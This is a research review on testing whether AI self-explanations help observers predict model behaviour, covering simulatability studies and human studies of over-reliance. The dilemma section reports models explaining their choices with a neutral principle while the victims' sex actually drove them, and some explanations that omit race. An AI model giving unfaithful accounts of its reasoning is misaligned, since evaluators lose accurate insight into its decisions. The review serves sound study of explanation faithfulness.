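The normalised version is the share of the observer's mistakes that the explanation removes, after subtracting any new mistakes it causes. It is 1 if the observer then predicts everything correctly, 0 if the explanation makes no overall difference, and negative if it makes the predictions worse.

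Suppose an evaluator must predict whether the payment screener will pass or hold a payment for each of the eight combinations of account age (A), payment size (B) and address (C). The evaluator believes that the screener holds only large payments from new accounts, so they get 5/8 right without an explanation. If someone gives them the explanation {A, B}, that a new account and a large payment are together enough for a hold, they keep the same rule and still get 5/8. If someone instead gives them {C}, that a foreign address is enough by itself, they add that condition and get 8/8. {C} therefore has a gain of 3/8 and a normalised gain of 1. {A, B} is equally true but scores 0 on both measures.

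This assumes that the evaluator adds the new condition to the old rule. Someone who concluded that only foreign addresses matter would get 7/8, because they would be wrong about large domestic payments from new accounts. Their normalised gain would be 2/3. An explanation's score depends on what the observer concludes from it, so the same explanation can score differently with different observers.

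### Choosing the test inputs

The score also depends on which changed inputs the test includes. The original payment involves a new account, a large sum and a foreign address.

| Test cases | No explanation | After {A, B} | After {C} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All eight combinations | 5/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |
| One change from the original payment | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| One or two changes | 3/6 | 3/6 | 6/6 |
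| Domestic addresses only | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |

The gain from {C} is 2/3 when the test stays close to the original payment and 3/8 when it covers everything, so raw gains from studies with different test inputs are not comparable. If the test includes only domestic addresses, it cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the evaluator's rule is already right about every case. The normalised gain is then undefined, since its formula divides by zero.

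Sampling the bank's real payments would not be much better, because few have a foreign address. Mayne and colleagues warn that the normalised gain becomes unstable when observers are nearly always right without an explanation.

They also criticise three common ways of choosing changed inputs. Changing one feature at a time cannot show whether an explanation conveys how features combine. Invented changes can produce impossible cases, as when an automated method changed a breast cancer patient's age to 30 to 39 but kept the statement that she reached menopause at 40 or later. And a change that moves too far from the original input tests knowledge the explanation never covered. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the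 answer, the observer has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

Mayne and colleagues keep the changed inputs realistic and relevant by using real records that differ from the original in at most two features. But real records contain few examples of rare combinations, and those may be the ones an evaluator is wrong about. A test for evaluators should therefore also include cases chosen because the evaluator's rule and the explanation lead to different predictions, even if such cases are rare in practice.

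### Self-explanations from 18 models

Mayne and colleagues ran their test on 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model read a short description and chose between two answers to a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or which group of people a self-driving car should hit. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of original and changed inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Five language models acted as observers.

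Self-explanations improved the observers' predictions for all 18 models. Average accuracy was between 64% and 75% without explanations and between 70% and 82% with them. The normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so even with the best set of explanations, observers made nearly two thirds as many mistakes as they did without them.

Some of those mistakes were unavoidable, because a model can give different answers when asked the same question again. For two models, the researchers calculated the normalised gain an observer would have achieved by always predicting the model's most common answer. It was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. With the models' self-explanations, the gain was only 36% and 35%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

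The gains also varied widely around their averages, depending on the task. The normalised gain was 43% for predicting diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. For one Gemma 3 model it was −30% on the moral dilemmas, so observers predicted its choices better without reading its explanations. Two models with gains of about 35% on the main datasets had gains of 9% and 3% on written questions designed to reveal social bias.

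Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model, and the smallest models had the highest rates. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. An evaluator who accepted the stated principle would not have suspected that the victims' sex mattered.

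The definition does not require the observers to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake rather than caused one. Concealed bias also does not seem to be the main source of misleading explanations. In the income data, they were more common when the changed input had a different level of education, but not when it had a different race, sex or age. Individual cases can still be worrying. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of one explanation of an income prediction, although its prediction changed when those details did.

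### Explanations borrowed from another model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help an observer, whatever its source. They replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family.

| Models explained | With their own explanations | With another family's explanations |
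| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were more useful in every model family, and the confidence intervals exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The Gemma models showed the advantage even though they do not produce written reasoning, which suggests that it does not come only from a model's access to its own written reasoning.

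A comparison between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates how the extra knowledge can improve predictions. Both models predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the models disagreed. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they used that model's explanation, and incorrectly when they used the other model's.

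Such cases are the exception, however. The borrowed explanations gave observers between 88% and 95% of the benefit, even though they came from a model that had no information about how the model being explained had reached its answer.

Part of this probably comes from the observers' tendency to expect a change too often when they had no explanation. When the model kept its answer, they predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation, and 12% to 20% of the time with a self-explanation. An explanation could have the same effect simply by making the original answer look well founded. Stronger observers wrongly predicted a change less often, and also gained less. The best two gained about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

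### People gain confidence more than accuracy

Mayne and colleagues used only language models to make the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well. They took yes/no questions that require some general knowledge, which GPT-4 had answered and explained, and changed each one in seven ways. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the changed questions, first without explanations and then with them, and rated their confidence.

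| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The students became much more confident but hardly more accurate. They gave about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could be chance. Everyone began without explanations, so practice may also have contributed to either change. Still, an evaluator who becomes more confident without predicting better may well check less, and would then be worse off for having read the explanation.

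The students also wrote down their reasons, which suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a criterion they could apply directly to the changed question. It did not help much when the change affected the condition on which the original answer depended. For example, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, partly because they have a different shape. The changed question was whether they could if someone altered them to match the pins' size, shape and weight.

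Hong and Roth produced questions of this kind by asking a language model what would have to be different for the opposite answer to be true, so these questions are close to contrastive ones. The students found them the hardest. Students predicted only 36% correctly without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than tossing a coin.

Explanations could also distract people. One student read that delivering mail was less dangerous than certain other jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as an example of a persuasive detail leading people to abandon a correct prediction.

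Explanations raised average accuracy by about 30 percentage points when GPT-3.5 Turbo acted as the judge, and by about 15 when the stronger GPT-4.1 did. These measured gains are far larger than the students', but the comparison is unfair. The students had to choose yes or no every time, whereas the language models could decline to guess and the researchers counted each refusal as an error.

In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 44% of the questions when it had no explanations and 77% when it had them. Its accuracy over all the questions, with declined questions counted as wrong, rose from 36% to 66%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 81% to 85%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 64% to 77%. More than half of the 30-point gain therefore came from the scoring rule, but the remaining gain of about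 13 points is still well above the students' two points.

Language models may not be good substitutes for people in this test. The judges' predictions matched the students' in about 60% of cases, and random guesses would match in about half. Chen and colleagues were more optimistic because GPT-4 agreed with people in their study about as well as people agreed with one another. But their annotators judged what followed logically from an explanation, which is a narrower task than guessing what a model will do, and they still agreed with one another only moderately.

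### Attributions compared with self-explanations

The test needs only predictions, so researchers can use it to compare very different kinds of explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-explanations with feature attributions expressed in words. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. GPT-5 mini acted as the observer and predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions.

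A program produced the attributions by altering parts of the input and measuring how much the model's answer changed. A template then turned the most influential parts into a statement that the model mainly relied on a particular sentence or word. The table gives the range of gains across the three models, counting only predictions that matched the model's answer exactly.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
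| --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Most influential sentence and its key words | 8 to 9 |
| Self-explanation after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | about 2 |
| Most influential word | −1 to 1 |

An explanation that used a plain template to name the right sentence was several times as useful as a model's own account after the fact. Naming single words did not help, probably because they lacked context. Having a language model rewrite the attribution made it more fluent but removed most of its usefulness, so fluency is not a reliable sign that an explanation will help evaluators.

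The large advantage of step-by-step reasoning is harder to generalise. Chen and colleagues found little difference between reasoning given before an answer and explanations given after it, as did Hong and Roth in their tests of language-model judges on yes/no questions. With the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that observers learned more from the short explanation addressed to the user than from the reasoning, which was about five times as long.

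The choice of test questions may explain the difference. When two questions concern the same passage, the reasoning about one can contain the answer to the other. In one example, a model's reasoning included the observation that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine. The observer then had to predict the model's answer to a second question, about when that office was founded. The observer predicted a date without the reasoning, but with it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

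This information improves predictions, but as with the borrowed explanations, most of the benefit comes from information about the task rather than the model. Hong and Roth gave the observer one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24 points, and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average.

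### Observers that solve the task themselves

An observer can also ignore the explanation and still do well. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as observers that had to predict how a text classifier would label new texts. One classifier labeled short biographies by whether the person was a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The observers received some combination of a task description, example texts with the classifier's labels, and explanations.

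The classifier had labelled half of the test texts wrongly, so an observer that always gave the correct label would match it 50% of the time. Yet on several datasets, observers given only the task description and the label names matched it more than 70% of the time. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without having seen any of its behaviour. Presumably some texts mislead different language models in similar ways.

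Adding explanations changed few of the observers' predictions, and the quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. For the biographies, one method associated the label "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another contrasted it with words such as "scholarship" and "professor". Observers averaged 71% with either method. Poché and colleagues also explicitly told the observers to reproduce another classifier's labels even when they disagreed with them, which generally lowered their scores.

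The results could mean that the explanations contained little the observers did not already know, or that the observers found it easier to label the texts themselves than to work out what the classifier would do. Poché and colleagues favour the second interpretation, partly because they saw the same pattern with three kinds of explanation and three of their four observers. Explanations helped most on the hardest task, which required telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence does not prove that the observers ignored the explanations on the other tasks.

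Something similar could happen with the payment screener. A language model trained on a great deal of text about fraud might predict, without an explanation, that a foreign address leads to a review. {C} would then not improve its predictions, even though the mistaken evaluator needs that explanation. The baseline has to come from an observer who shares the evaluator's expectations, or the test will measure whether the explanation is new to someone with different expectations.

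Evaluators can hide the label names to stop observers from solving the task themselves. Instead of "dentist" and "surgeon", the observer sees "Class 0" and "Class 1" and has to work out from the examples and explanations what each one stands for. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. They built a dummy explanation that gave only the label's real name, so that the explanation for Class 1 might be "surgeon". It contained nothing about how the classifier decides, but it scored higher than every genuine method because an observer who knew what the classes meant could go back to labelling the texts itself.

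Removing the names from the explanations would not fully solve this, because synonyms and related words give the same information away. Poché and colleagues recommend several precautions:

- Include a large share of cases that the classifier gets wrong, since these depend most on how it in particular behaves.
- Run the dummy explanation as a comparison whenever the labels are hidden.
- Use several observers, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately.
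- Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the observer cannot easily solve from what it already knows.

Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. But stronger models might also solve the task better without explanations, which would leave less room for improvement.

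Some of this criticism does not apply to the findings of Mayne and colleagues. The researchers subtract what observers could predict without the explanation. The models they studied also gave the correct answer only about 58% of the time on the datasets with known answers, so an observer could not predict the models' answers well just by knowing the correct ones. But a gain over the baseline can still come from general information about the task, as the borrowed explanations suggest.

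### Whether predictive value is faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues treat their measure as a test of faithfulness, reasoning that an observer who knows a model's real criteria should be able to predict its behaviour on related inputs. Their test also has a practical advantage over planted hints. As models become harder to manipulate, hints sway fewer answers, which leaves fewer to examine, whereas any model will respond to relevant changes in a patient's record. Hase and Potts rely on the same connection between knowing a model's criteria and predicting its behaviour when they use an observer's predictions to train models to report what influenced them.

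Faithfulness and predictive value are different things, because a faithful explanation can have no predictive value for a particular observer. {A, B} is a true account of why the screener held the payment, but it leaves the evaluator's predictions unchanged. Chen and colleagues give the more extreme example of a list of all the numbers inside a model, which is perfectly faithful but which no person could use to predict anything.

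Conversely, *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, warns that an explanation can help an observer predict a model that is usually right, even if the method that produced the explanation used no information about the model's internals. The dummy explanation from Poché and colleagues is a clear example.

An explanation can even lead to perfect predictions and still be false. The maze agent followed the floor, but someone who believed "it goes to where the reward is" would have correctly predicted nearly every turn in the mazes where Déletang and colleagues first observed it. Testing the explanation only on naturally occurring inputs would not have revealed the error.

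*ALMANACS* tests observers on inputs that differ systematically from the examples they have seen, so that they must extrapolate from an understanding of the model. This makes it harder for a false explanation to pass, but only if the new inputs separate the factor the explanation names from the one that really drives the model. To choose such inputs deliberately, someone has to think of that other factor first.

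Calling the result "predictive value" is therefore safer, and it is enough for many evaluators, because they want to know what the system will do. Hong and Roth take this view in their study with people and do not claim that the explanations were faithful. Evidence for faithfulness requires more, such as an advantage over explanations borrowed from other models. By that standard, only 2 to 4 of the roughly 30 percentage points gained support Mayne and colleagues' claim, because that is how much better models' own explanations did than borrowed ones.

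Mayne and colleagues also note that their measure is an average, which may offer too little assurance where a single failure could be serious. Their tasks gave the models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and the researchers say it is an open question how well the results would apply to a model that was trying to conceal its reasoning.

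## Testing with people whether explanations correct their picture of the system

Language models are convenient observers, but they may not react to an explanation as people do. Researchers who test explanations with people measure at least four outcomes, and they often treat success on one as evidence for the others:

- **Satisfaction:** people find the explanation clear, helpful or trustworthy.
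- **Understanding of the model:** they can predict what the system will do, or name what drives its outputs.
- **Noticing a wrong output:** they reject the system's output when it is wrong.
- **Accuracy of the final decision:** the person and the system together reach the right answer.

A compliance officer using the payment screener can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An officer who reads that the screener held a payment because it was large and came from a new account may be satisfied with the explanation and still wrongly expect small foreign payments to pass. Another may know the screener's rule perfectly but fail to notice that it has held an honest payment, because the rule doesn't show who is honest. A third may notice the mistake without understanding the rule, because they know the customer. An officer who accepts every output of a screener that is right 95%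 of the time will make the right decision 95% of the time without noticing any of its mistakes.

### Designing a study of understanding

If the task is unfamiliar, people can't predict a system's outputs by working out the right answer themselves. Testing a system with a known fault also helps, because people can't predict faulty outputs from common sense alone, and the fault gives researchers something definite to ask them to find. The test also needs a group that sees no explanation, because people learn from watching a system and from feedback.

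Researchers also need to measure what people expected beforehand, or they cannot tell whether an explanation corrected anything. This conflicts with using an unfamiliar task, which removes the mistaken beliefs that evaluators bring with them. One solution is to create a mistaken belief first. For the screener, researchers could show participants only domestic payments, so that they conclude that the screener holds only large payments from new accounts. Participants would then predict the output for all eight combinations of account age, payment size and address, before and after an explanation. Two rates would summarise the change:

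correction rate = (wrong before and right after) / (wrong before)

damage rate = (right before and wrong after) / (right before)

Suppose people are told that a foreign address is enough for a hold. Someone who adds this to their old rule has a correction rate of 3/3 and a damage rate of 0/5. Someone who concludes that only foreign addresses matter also corrects all three mistakes, but has a damage rate of 1/5. A comparison group should answer twice without an explanation, because a second attempt can change people's answers by itself.

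None of the studies below combines all four features.

### An early test with irrelevant features

In *Alterfactual Explanations*, Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) used an imaginary AI that detects forged historical documents. It receives a document's word count, parchment colour and year, and few people have intuitions about how these relate to forgery. Regardless of the year, the AI labels a document as forged if it has at most 50 words, or if it has 51 to 150 words and the parchment is light or medium.

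The researchers wanted to know whether people benefit from learning which features don't affect the AI's decision. For example, the AI labels a 40-word document from 150 BC, written on dark parchment, as forged. A counterfactual explanation changes the word count to 51, and the AI then labels the document as authentic. An alterfactual explanation changes the irrelevant features as much as possible, to light parchment and AD 200, and the AI still labels the document as forged.

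The 113 online participants saw alterfactual explanations, counterfactual ones, both or neither. Those who saw only alterfactual explanations judged the relevance of the three features better than any other group, including the one without explanations (d = 0.82). Most of the advantage concerned parchment colour, which matters only sometimes. But the groups did not differ significantly when predicting the AI's verdict on eight documents, and the three explanation groups were about equally satisfied, so using only one of these measures would have given a misleading picture.

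The comparison is also seriously flawed because the researchers moved participants who never opened an explanation into the no-explanation group, so the groups were no longer randomly assigned. Judging by the satisfaction statistics, only 45 people remained in the three explanation groups, compared with about 85 if assignment had been equal.

The idea could still suit evaluators, because a statement such as "Even if the account were old and the sum small, this payment would go to review" directly contradicts the mistaken belief about the screener. Strictly, this is a semifactual, because the changes it describes bring the payment closer to passing. After them, one further change would release the payment, whereas the original payment needs two. Mertes and colleagues did not test semifactuals.

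### How correct an explanation has to be

Researchers often score explanations by how closely they match what drives the model, and assume that a closer match helps people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 online participants, who predicted whether an AI would label a wavy line A or B. The label was A if one short stretch of the line contained a peak, and B if it contained a valley. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily find the important stretch by eye. A heat map marked this stretch but did not indicate whether it contained a peak or a valley.

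The researchers wrote the rule themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew the correct explanation and could shift the heat map away from it by an exact amount. In four groups of about 50 people, the heat map overlapped the important stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the correct area | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
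| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The two lowest groups did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, although their heat maps still covered more than half of the right area. Both groups were significantly less accurate than the group with fully correct explanations. The comparison between the groups with 100% and 85% correct explanations was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7.

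Some participants worked out how to predict the labels and others didn't, which the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% right, while others stayed near chance. In the two groups with the least correct explanations, nobody got more than 75% right. Making the explanations less correct therefore mainly reduced the number of people who succeeded.

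Of the 23 successful participants, only 12 could name the pattern. Nine described a different one and two reported none. Some may have learned to use the heat map without forming an accurate picture of the rule, though an abstract pattern is also hard to put into words. This could be a problem for auditors, who have to write down what a system does so that others can check it.

Participants judged their own understanding poorly. In the two lowest groups, 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct explanations. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the explanations were fully correct, and mostly not at all otherwise.

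Every participant saw a heat map, so the experiment cannot show whether a misplaced heat map is worse than none. The imaginary AI was always right, so a correct explanation of the AI was also a correct account of the task. Evaluators often need to understand a system that follows a bad rule, a case Baer and colleagues leave to future work.

### Recognising where a model is weak

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately used a faulty model that predicts hourly bike rentals from the weather, season and time. They trained it on too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. They compared it with a model trained on all the data to find where it was most wrong.

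All 42 participants saw graphs of how each feature affected the predictions. One group could also ask a chatbot about the graphs and the model, while the other had a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants practised with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. They then lost access to the chatbot or list, made new predictions, and answered questions about how the model behaved and where it made serious errors.

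| | Chatbot | Fixed list | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of the model | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Recognition of weak regions | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |
| Average prediction error, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model |

No difference between the two groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this. But the reported test implies a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points for the difference in recognising weak regions, so either group could still have a moderate advantage.

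Participants predicted rentals better than the model did, yet they failed to identify about two thirds of its weak regions. Their prediction errors alone would have given a much more favourable impression of what they knew about the model. They may have improved on its predictions by using common sense about cycling in strong winds, or by learning from the feedback. Everyone saw the graphs and had some form of help, so the study does not show that the graphs or the help improved their understanding.

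### Predicting where a translation will fail

Accuracy scores can also mislead when people can avoid mistakes by rejecting everything that looks doubtful. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), participants heard French passages and read machine translations. They could accept each sentence or send it to a professional translator for a charge, which discouraged them from rejecting every doubtful sentence. A program then used the resulting text to answer a question.

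A correct answer earned 12 points, minus an equal share of the 12 for each sentence sent away. In a passage of four sentences, each one sent away took off 3 points, so sending all four left none. Participants lost 6 points if they missed an error that made the program answer wrongly. To score well, they had to know which sentences the system was likely to have got wrong.

The 45 participants, split into three groups of 15, worked through 16 passages. One group got no explanation, another saw the system's transcript of the French speech, and the third saw likely translation errors highlighted.

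| Explanation | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlights produced the highest accuracy and the lowest score, because people often sent away whatever was highlighted. The highlighting software also had access to a correct English version. Real users would not have one, so their highlights would probably be less accurate.

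The effect of the transcript depended on how well people knew French. Participants with intermediate French averaged 56.7 points with it and 30.0 without any explanation, a gain the researchers report as significant. Fluent speakers averaged 54.2 with it and 71.0 without. Han and colleagues suggest that the transcript may have led fluent speakers to listen less closely. Each subgroup had only five or six people, so the pattern needs a larger test.

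Participants learned most readily from translations that were incomplete or unnatural, or from speech that was noisy or easy to mishear. They had more trouble using the topic as a cue, although the system did worse on sport than on science. Someone who learns to look for awkward wording may still miss a fluent mistranslation.

### Wrong inferences from correct explanations

People can also misread a correct explanation. In the interviews by Xuan and colleagues, seven of the nine participants assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones for the original decision. All nine made a similar mistake with curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature varied. They took a steep curve to mean that the feature was important. They also assumed that one applicant's curves applied to others.

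The first mistake would matter for the screener. Suppose an evaluator reads that the original payment would have passed with a domestic address and an older account. They might conclude that the amount is irrelevant, although the payment would also have passed with a domestic address and a smaller amount.

In the online study with 316 participants, six of the ten test questions could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants saw either feature-importance scores or curves, and some first practised with a chatbot that they could not use during the test. The table gives the share of these six questions that participants answered correctly.

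| Help during practice | Importance scores | Curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot points out the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot also provides a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants who used the full version of the chatbot also did better on questions that could be answered from the explanation. For importance scores, they got 80.4% of these right, compared with 67.6% without a chatbot, so learning to answer "cannot tell" more often cannot explain all of their gain. The chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without help, which may account for some of their advantage. The extra time cannot explain much of the difference between the two chatbots, because those groups took about equally long.

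Xuan and colleagues did not test whether knowing an explanation's limits helps people catch a system's mistakes.

### Over-reliance on wrong answers

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. The accuracy of final decisions can hide it:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of cases the AI gets right, a is how often people give the right answer in those cases, and r is how often they give the right answer when the AI is wrong. If p is high, people's overall accuracy depends mostly on a, and even a large fall in r barely lowers it.

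*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem in a study of 80 online workers in five groups. Each worker judged whether each of 20 claims was true, drawn from a collection that people had written to be hard to verify. The explanations came from the version of ChatGPT available at the time, now long out of date.

| Help | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
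| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Explanations and passages led to almost the same overall accuracy, but people needed one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with explanations did worse than people with no help. Based on these results, explanations lead to higher accuracy than passages only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, and ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. If a tester deliberately chooses difficult cases, the AI's accuracy could easily fall below that threshold.

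Another group saw two explanations side by side, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The argument against it was that proposals for future missions were evidence of further visits, and that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13.

The paired explanations reduced over-reliance, but where ChatGPT's single explanation had been right, accuracy was lower with the pair (73%) than with the single explanation (87%). Overall, the pair did not significantly outperform the Wikipedia passages. This group also saw no verdict from ChatGPT, so some of the reduction in over-reliance may have come from hiding the verdict rather than from presenting both sides. The paired explanations are contrastive, but they justify each possible answer without describing what led the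 model to choose one.

### Explanations alongside the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that also forms a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Each of the 208 online participants saw eight claims with an AI's verdict, its level of certainty and two source documents that they could open with a click. For each claim, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong on half of the claims.

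One group saw reasons for the AI's verdict, and another saw reasons for its level of certainty, such as a conflict between the documents. The third group saw only the verdict and level of certainty restated.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong | Opened all the evidence | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restatement only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% | 3.3 |
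| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% | 3.9 |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% | 3.8 |

People rated both kinds of reasons as significantly more helpful than the restatement, but neither significantly changed how often they used right or wrong verdicts. Those who saw reasons were less likely to open all the documents. Still, participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more often than any other source of information.

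Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can easily read the evidence. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without it. Participants could also avoid a wrong verdict by choosing more research, without working out what was wrong.

### The same kind of help on two tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the value of explanations differed between tasks. In one experiment, 100 students tried to find the missing panel in visual patterns. Students without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and explanations, heat maps and probabilities gave no significant benefit over seeing the AI's answer alone.

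Cohen and colleagues also measured how often people chose the right answer when the AI's answer was wrong. People did so in 16.2% of these cases when they saw a language model's explanation, and in 37.5% when they saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option. Each group had only 20 people, and the overall difference among the four AI groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

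The results were different when 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 60% of the questions.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
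| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points over the answer alone. By the formula above, 16 of those points came from accepting right answers more often and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Even so, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

The evidence on corrections is less reliable than the evidence on accuracy. The paper gives identical test statistics for both, so one set may be a copying error. The measure of corrections also leaves out people who rightly rejected the AI's answer but then chose another wrong one, although an evaluator who did this would have noticed the AI's mistake.

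Buçinca and colleagues' exercise study showed a different split, with more learning but no less over-reliance.

### Finding the faulty step

Evaluators who read a model's written reasoning often have to find where it went wrong. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six output formats on 50 participants, including a bare answer, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. GPT-5 produced the reasoning for questions on arithmetic, facts and logic.

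The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format. They planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 pieces of reasoning. Participants had to notice and locate any error. Some of the reasoning they saw was correct, so the researchers could count false alarms.

Participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, but they found errors better with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms, and participants trusted them highly and were less willing to check them. A clear structure can evidently make reasoning look easier to assess without helping people find its errors.

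Two aspects of the experiment's design call for caution. Only 27 of the 140 candidate problems met the requirement that every format give the right answer, so the experiment probably excluded many harder problems. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only two of the six formats, which makes the overall comparison of formats uneven.

### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

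Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation in an experiment with 27 students. The students solved each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. They could change their answer at each stage.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
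| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate, and explanations had much the same effect on Hong and Roth's students.

One reason is that a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation too. How much a convincing explanation should change a reader's mind depends on how often wrong answers have one:

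odds of being right afterwards = odds beforehand × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time and gives convincing explanations for 90% of its right answers. If it also gives them for 80% of its wrong answers, a convincing explanation should raise the reader's confidence in an answer only from 60% to 63%. If it gives them for just 30% of its wrong answers, confidence should rise to 82%. Readers usually don't know how often the AI explains wrong answers convincingly, and they could estimate it only by finding out which of the convincingly explained answers they had read were wrong.

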